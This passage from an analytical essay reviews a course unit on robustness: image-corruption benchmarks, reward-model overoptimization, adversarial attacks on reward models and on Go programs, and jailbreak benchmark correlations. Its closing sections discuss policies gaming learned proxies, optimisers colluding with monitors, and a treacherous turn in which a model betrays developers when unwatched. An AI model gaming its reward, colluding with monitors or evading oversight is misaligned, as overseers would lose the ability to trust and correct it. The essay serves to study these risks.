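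It is based on the idea that useful variety comes from structure as well as randomness. In tests of different picture sources, fractals and feature visualizations together gave 30.5% error on corrupted images, compared with 34.5% for 300,000 random photographs, although the photographs gave slightly better accuracy on clean images.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared methods on five measures. These are the results on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories:

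| Measure | Normal training | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Error on corrupted images | 50.0% | 35.4% | 30.5% |
| Answers that change between similar frames | 10.7% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Error under a PGD attack, budget 2/255 | 96.8% | 95.6% | 92.9% |
| Calibration error | 31.2% | 18.8% | 8.1% |
| Anomaly detection (higher is better) | 77.7% | 84.9% | 89.3% |

Calibration error is the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The anomaly score measures how well the model's confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images; guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. On ImageNet, PixMix lowered the mCE from 78.2% to 65.8%. It also lowered the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.6%, whereas adversarial training usually raises it.

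The paper's claim to improve all existing safety measures is too strong. A model with a 92.9% error rate under attack is hardly robust, especially when the attack budget is a quarter of the usual one for small images. On ImageNet, the same budget reduced every method's accuracy to zero, and Hendrycks and colleagues left those results out of their tables.

The PixMix paper also tested AugMix without its consistency term, because that term requires at least three times as much memory. On ImageNet-P, which again scores models relative to AlexNet, this reduced AugMix got 52.7% and PixMix 51.1%, where lower is better. The AugMix paper had reported 37.4% for the full method, from almost the same baseline. The training set-ups differ, but PixMix's lead in consistency may well depend on leaving out AugMix's consistency term.

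### ImageNet-A: photographs that a model got wrong

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs without artificial corruptions, introduced by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet categories and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, could appear, and picked clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the network filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the hand selection.

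DenseNet-121, which was not used to filter the images, classified about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same categories, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students got about 90% on ImageNet-A. Many errors came from background, colour or texture. Networks mistook feeders for hummingbirds and snow for shovels, and they classified a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in successive frames.

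The images were filtered using ResNet-50, but they are also difficult for other models. DenseNet-121 got only 2% of them right. It would have got about 90% right if its errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, so the two networks share most of these weaknesses. Hendrycks's dissertation reports that Vision Transformers, which have a very different design, also struggle with the images.

A comparison between models is less fair. The dataset leaves out photographs that ResNet-50 gets right, even when other networks get them wrong, so ResNet-50 scores close to zero by construction. A network that makes just as many mistakes overall, but different ones, will look better. The score also doesn't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, since only about one in a thousand of the downloaded dragonfly photographs made it into the test.

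### Do gains on artificial corruptions carry over?

ImageNet-C is useful only if models that perform better on simulated corruptions, such as fog, also perform better under real changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found "often little to no transfer" from artificial shifts to natural ones.

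Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, replied to an earlier version of that work with four new datasets. The best known is ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. ImageNet itself was meant to contain only photographs. They used the datasets to test four proposed remedies: larger models, self-attention (components that relate distant parts of an image), varied data augmentation, and pretraining on more data. Error rates on ImageNet-R were as follows:

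| Network | Photographs, same categories | ImageNet-R | Gap, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| with pretraining on ten times the labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| with self-attention | 7.0% | 63.2% | 56.2 |
| with AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| with AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| with L∞ adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

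DeepAugment, introduced in the same paper, passes pictures through an image-processing network while randomly altering its weights and signals. Adversarial training has the smallest gap in the table only because it greatly lowers accuracy on photographs, and its error on ImageNet-R is the highest.

Larger models and augmentation passed this test, while self-attention and pretraining hardly helped. All four remedies helped on ImageNet-C and on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. On DeepFashion Remixed, which varies the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothes, none helped much beyond what higher accuracy on ordinary images would explain.

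The last dataset consists of shopfronts from Google's street photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shops misclassified 27.2% of similar images and 28.6% of images from an older camera, but 56.7% of images from France. AugMix lowered the French figure to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested only augmentation on this dataset because they could keep each copy for just 30 days.

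Networks with similar errors on photographs differ by several points on ImageNet-R, which counts against the hypothesis that ordinary accuracy alone determines accuracy under shift. The experiments also count against the hypothesis that artificial training changes can't help with natural shifts, because AugMix helped with paintings and real blur. The results support the hypothesis that networks rely too heavily on texture, but texture can't explain the failure on French shops.

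*The Many Faces of Robustness* goes too far in calling its results a "resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks. Of its four new datasets, augmentation helped on the two that change texture or fine detail but did little on the two that change geography or viewpoint. This is compatible with Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to synthetic shifts "often" transfers little or not at all to natural ones. A good ImageNet-C score is some evidence that a model will handle blurry images, but very little evidence that it will handle images from another country. Hendrycks's slides for a talk, *Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Computer Vision and NLP*, conclude more cautiously that no existing technique consistently improves robustness.

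### Larger models and more data

Larger models did better on several of these tests. In one series of ResNets, mCE fell from 80.6% with 50 layers to 74.0% with 152 and 68.5% with 500. On ImageNet-R, a ResNeXt with 25 million weights had an error rate of 62.3%, compared with 57.5% for one with 88 million.

The effect of data is harder to interpret. Pretraining the larger ResNeXt on about a billion Instagram pictures cut its ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2%, a far greater gain than any in the table. But Instagram is full of drawings, toys and tattoos, so ImageNet-R may hardly be a shift for a network pretrained on Instagram pictures. Pretraining on ten times the usual number of labelled images, taken from ImageNet's own larger collection, barely changed the result, which suggests that the kind of data mattered more than the amount.

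The same problem affects any recent model trained on pictures from across the web. A high score on ImageNet-R could mean that the model generalises from photographs to drawings, or that it was trained on drawings. Either is useful for recognising drawings, but only the first is evidence that the model will cope with something new. The results above date from 2019 to 2021 and do not show how current models score. Zimmerli and colleagues could not separate the effects of size and data in their 2025 comparison either.

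### Can average error measure tail risk?

The participant who found no particularly extreme stressors in the lecture also objected, in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, that none of its examples of failure seemed more severe than the others. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, which would count mistaking a toy for a candle and missing a pedestrian as one error each. ImageNet-A comes closest to accounting for severity because its makers chose categories so distinct that confusing them would be an egregious mistake, but its score is still plain accuracy.

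A measure based on the risk equation would weight each corruption by how often it occurs and how much harm an error then does. The mCE weights corruptions only by dividing by AlexNet's errors, so one extra percentage point of error counts for more on a mild corruption than on one that AlexNet mostly failed. A measure of tail risk would often need to give more weight to errors on the severe corruptions.

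Averaging can also hide a complete failure. Suppose one model has an error rate of 30% on all 15 corruptions, and another has 25% on fourteen of them and 95% in fog. The second has the better average, 29.7%, but would be a terrible choice for a car in a foggy region. *WILDS* partly deals with this. When the mix of groups in the data changes, it typically scores a model on its worst group, such as the region where its accuracy on satellite images is lowest. A worst-group score would expose the failure in fog, but only if fog were one of the groups.

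Woodside, the course contributor, agreed with the participant that it is unclear how such image techniques would scale to much more powerful models, but said they can show what general robustness requires. That is a reasonable defence of the benchmarks as research tools. Developers can use a high average error as a sign that a model breaks easily outside its training data, but a model with a low average error, like one with high accuracy on an ordinary test, may still fail dangerously in rare cases.

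## The argument that robustness matters for safety

The unit's case for robustness depends less on misread photographs than on AI systems that score or watch other AI systems. Students meet the argument in "Open Problems in AI X-Risk", the required essay that Hendrycks co-wrote. Hendrycks (2023), in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a workshop talk, gives a later version. The argument has four premises:

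1. AI systems will pursue goals that learned proxies score, and other models will watch for harmful behaviour.
2. A system that optimises a proxy acts as the proxy's adversary, whatever its intent.
3. Greater general ability will not remove the proxy's weaknesses.
4. Research can reduce those weaknesses without making AI more capable in general.

Together, these claims would mean that weak proxies are dangerous and that safety researchers should work on them now instead of waiting for more capable models.

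### Scores that stand in for a goal

Developers already train AI systems on learned scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. If r is the reward model's score for an answer to prompt x, the usual training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

where σ converts the gap between the scores into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when the preferred answer leads by 3. The developer then trains a language model, called the policy, to write answers with high scores. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, note that developers also use reward models to select training data and to moderate answers.

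The problem remains when a written list of criteria replaces the reward model. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites research in which models learned to meet the literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers fell.

Hendrycks suggests that a human value function with full adversarial robustness should be safe to optimise. That is true only if the function represents the right values. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model could reproduce those human judgements perfectly, even under adversarial attack, and still reward the wrong behaviour.

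### What happens when a policy optimises a proxy

In his talk, Hendrycks calls a policy that optimises a proxy "functionally adversarial" to that proxy. Even without any intent to cheat, a policy that searches for high scores will find both good answers and answers that the proxy scores too highly, because each score is the answer's true value plus the proxy's error.

An image attacker searches in much the same way, but can change the image only up to a fixed limit. A policy can write anything, so researchers measure how far it has moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ.

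Gao and colleagues measured the effect of this optimisation. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judgement. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The gold model scored the results.

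With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores closely fitted

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

where α governs the early gains and β the later losses. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then checked it with 60,000.

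Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. If the error is independent of true quality and both follow bell curves with the same spread, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality on average, so further optimization is inefficient but still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops being useful. The policy itself causes this distribution shift, a problem common to the unit's two lectures.

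Larger proxies were more robust, with β falling smoothly as they grew. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion weights did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, which is reassuring, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can.

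Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a similar design with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They concluded that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, only more data can raise the limit, and it does so slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises it by about 41%. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, so a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside the dataset. Real reward models do generalise between answers, but the formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. Collecting more preferences therefore looks like an expensive way to make a proxy safe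 under heavy optimization.

### Making proxies harder to exploit

Adversarial training is a more direct remedy. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to produce answers that one reward model scored above average and a second scored very low. They tried this on three leading reward models and asked people to compare the results with ordinary answers. An attack counted as successful if people preferred the answer the reward model had ranked lower. The success rate was 100% for a model with 27 billion weights, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. The smallest model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the middle one to long answers containing gibberish, and the largest to text without punctuation.

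To defend against the attack, they added about 1,000 such answers to a reward model's training data as rejected examples, trained a new reward model, and attacked that one. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained with the final reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. As with image defences, the failure of one attack is weak evidence that others would fail, and this attack misses any bad answer that both reward models score too highly.

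In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training to harden a reward model. They then trained one policy with that reward model and another with an ordinary one, and had a language model judge the answers. In one setting, the judge preferred the first policy 46.3% of the time and the second 42.6%, and the rest were ties. The difference is statistically significant but small.

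Retraining may not always be necessary. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each containing a good answer and one that exploited a known weakness, and found severe failures in particular categories. Its remedy edits the reward model's last step, which turns internal features into a score, so that features linked to exploitation count for less. This improved robustness and preserved the models' general performance.

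These experiments support Hendrycks's proposal that more robust proxies would reduce gaming, but they do not show that any proxy can withstand a much stronger optimiser.

### Superhuman Go programs still have weaknesses

Hendrycks writes that general capabilities barely help adversarial robustness. A common objection is that a superintelligent system would not fall for simple tricks. The board game Go is a good test of this objection because Go programs play far better than any human and train against an opponent from the start.

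In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The attackers could run the network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained an adversary through repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data.

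Their first adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers blocked that trick, a new adversary learned to make KataGo build a large ring of stones and then overlook that the ring was about to be captured. This adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million visits of search per move.

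The adversaries lost to human amateurs, so they had found particular weaknesses rather than become better at Go. The ring attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could carry it out themselves.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
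|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo trained on examples of the ring attack | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer in place of a convolutional network | Ring with a dense board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. KataGo's developer had trained it on positions from the original attack, and the retrained program reliably beat the original adversary. The program from the nine-round defence lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of that program's compute, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Stopping a known attack took little compute compared with finding enough different attacks to train against. In the nine-round defence, the attacks used 18 times as much compute as the retraining.

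This is strong evidence that superhuman performance does not automatically bring robustness, but weaker evidence about AI systems with broader abilities. A human novice can avoid the ring attack once someone explains it, but KataGo cannot learn from an explanation. The programs also learned by playing themselves, which may have left them with little experience of unusual strategies. The third defence makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause, but it does not show whether the cause is self-play or a more general weakness of neural networks.

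"Barely" is also too strong as a general claim. Larger proxies were more robust in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and more search made KataGo harder to beat. Greater ability seems to reduce some weaknesses without removing them, and a patient attacker needs to find only one of those that remain.

### Does the research improve safety or just capability?

Hendrycks wants safety research to avoid capabilities externalities, which are side effects that increase a model's general ability. In his 2023 talk, he describes a researcher who trains a model on ten times as much data, sees a safety score rise, and writes a paper about improved safety. The model has improved at almost everything, so the paper adds little to what developers would have done anyway. He recommends reporting a measure of general ability alongside the safety score.

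Two years after the course began, he and his colleagues applied this idea to robustness benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). They ranked language models by a combined score on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and image models by ordinary ImageNet accuracy. They then compared these rankings with rankings on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and a negative correlation means more able models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. They count anything below 40% as low.

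| Benchmark | Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---:|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an earlier network misclassified | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and other changes to text | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes | 45.8% |
| GCG | Gradient-guided text that elicits harmful answers | −28.4% |
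| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Small pixel changes, budget 8/255 | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreak prompts that another language model wrote | −42.8% |

Robustness to PGD, the main attack in the adversarial lecture, measures something other than general ability. But scores on ImageNet-A and ANLI, both on the reading list for distribution shift, mostly track general ability. Premises 3 and 4 both fail for these two datasets, because more capable models do better on them without any special safety research, and a higher score is poor evidence of progress in safety.

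"Open Problems" gives adversarial robustness its own entry but has none for long tails, and it does not explain the omission.

Research on distribution shift can still be useful despite these correlations. They describe differences between existing models, and a training method can still make a particular network more robust. A high correlation also does not show how many errors remain, which matters if rare errors cause most of the harm. Ren and colleagues accept that comparing methods on the same model, or using scores that control for general ability, can isolate progress in safety. But they observe that early research on corruptions proposed such scores and later work moved away from them.

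A less obvious problem is that work on adversarial robustness could make AI more capable as well as safer. Hendrycks bases his claim that such externalities are easy to avoid mainly on image models, where adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy. His safety argument, however, is about proxies. A more robust reward model lets a developer optimise a policy for longer, and experiments by Bukharin, Tamber and their colleagues produced policies that judges preferred. In the same essay, Hendrycks warns that training on people's preferences about tasks has clear externalities because people prefer smarter models. A robust proxy for general helpfulness could have the same effect. The externality should be smaller for a proxy that scores only wellbeing or harm, which is closer to what Hendrycks has in mind.

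The same experiments weaken the objection that making models robust reduces their accuracy too much. Adversarial training raised the score of Bukharin and colleagues' reward model on a standard benchmark from 83.3% to 84.0%. In Tamber and colleagues' main comparison, average accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%. Image classifiers lose far more accuracy when made robust. However, many attacks still work despite the defences used in these experiments.

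### Will image methods transfer?

Hendrycks acknowledges that little knowledge has passed between image and text research. He defends the focus on images, arguing that gradient attacks are especially strong there and so give researchers an early view of what a powerful optimiser can do. Woodside, the course contributor, claimed only that image techniques can show what general robustness requires.

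Tamber and colleagues tested one such transfer. Text has no pixels to adjust, so they applied a one-step version of PGD to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside a model. Without adversarial training, simple edits to a rejected answer raised its score above the better answer's in 93.3% of cases, after an average of 98 steps. PGD training lowered this rate to 89.0% and raised the average to 148 steps. Training on the text edits themselves lowered the success rate to 67.0%, and a combination of methods lowered it to 62.7%. These rates are high partly because the attacker was allowed up to 512 steps.

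The general idea of training against an attacker carried over to text, but the method from image research was among the weaker versions. Even the combined defence did little against word changes that a language model suggested, which still succeeded in 97.0% of cases. Stronger PGD training did not reliably help against unrelated sentences inserted into a text. Woodside's defence fits these results well because image research gave researchers a useful approach that they still had to adapt to text.

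### Could an optimiser and its proxy collude?

"Open Problems" lists the more radical criticism that any two intelligent agents able to reason about each other will necessarily collude. If so, making a proxy harder to fool would be useless, because the proxy would willingly help the optimiser.

The criticism gives no argument for the word "necessarily". Two agents might have conflicting goals, or no way to trust each other. An ordinary reward model only returns a score and does not plan, so it is unclear what it could gain from an agreement. The criticism is stronger if developers use capable agents as judges or monitors. Robustness would reduce such a monitor's mistakes but would not stop it from lying. Hendrycks says elsewhere in the essay that honesty and transparency undercut collusion, so robustness is only one part of the defence.

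### Certificates and the treacherous turn

*Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* suggests that research on certified robustness might one day guarantee that a model will not take a "treacherous turn" in certain situations. A treacherous turn is a sudden betrayal by a model that had seemed cooperative, for example once it can no longer be stopped.

Existing certificates cover only small changes to a given input. To rule out betrayal, a developer would have to define mathematically which situations the guarantee covers and which actions count as betrayal. The guarantee would also have to hold over a long series of actions, not just one prediction. Choosing the situations is the hardest part. A model might turn on its developers because it detects that nobody is watching, and that information may not correspond to any small numerical change in an earlier input.

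Even a simple hidden trigger can be too large for current robustness certificates to cover. Suppose a model misbehaves when it sees a sticky note that covers 20 × 20 pixels of an image and changes each of the 1,200 colour values by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 size of the change is √1,200 × 0.3, or about 10.4, which is roughly 20 times the radius of 0.5 in the ImageNet result for randomized smoothing. A certificate could still guarantee against some hidden behaviour by ruling out much fainter triggers around particular images. Covering a model that chooses when to betray people would require a usable definition of betrayal and then a different kind of certificate.
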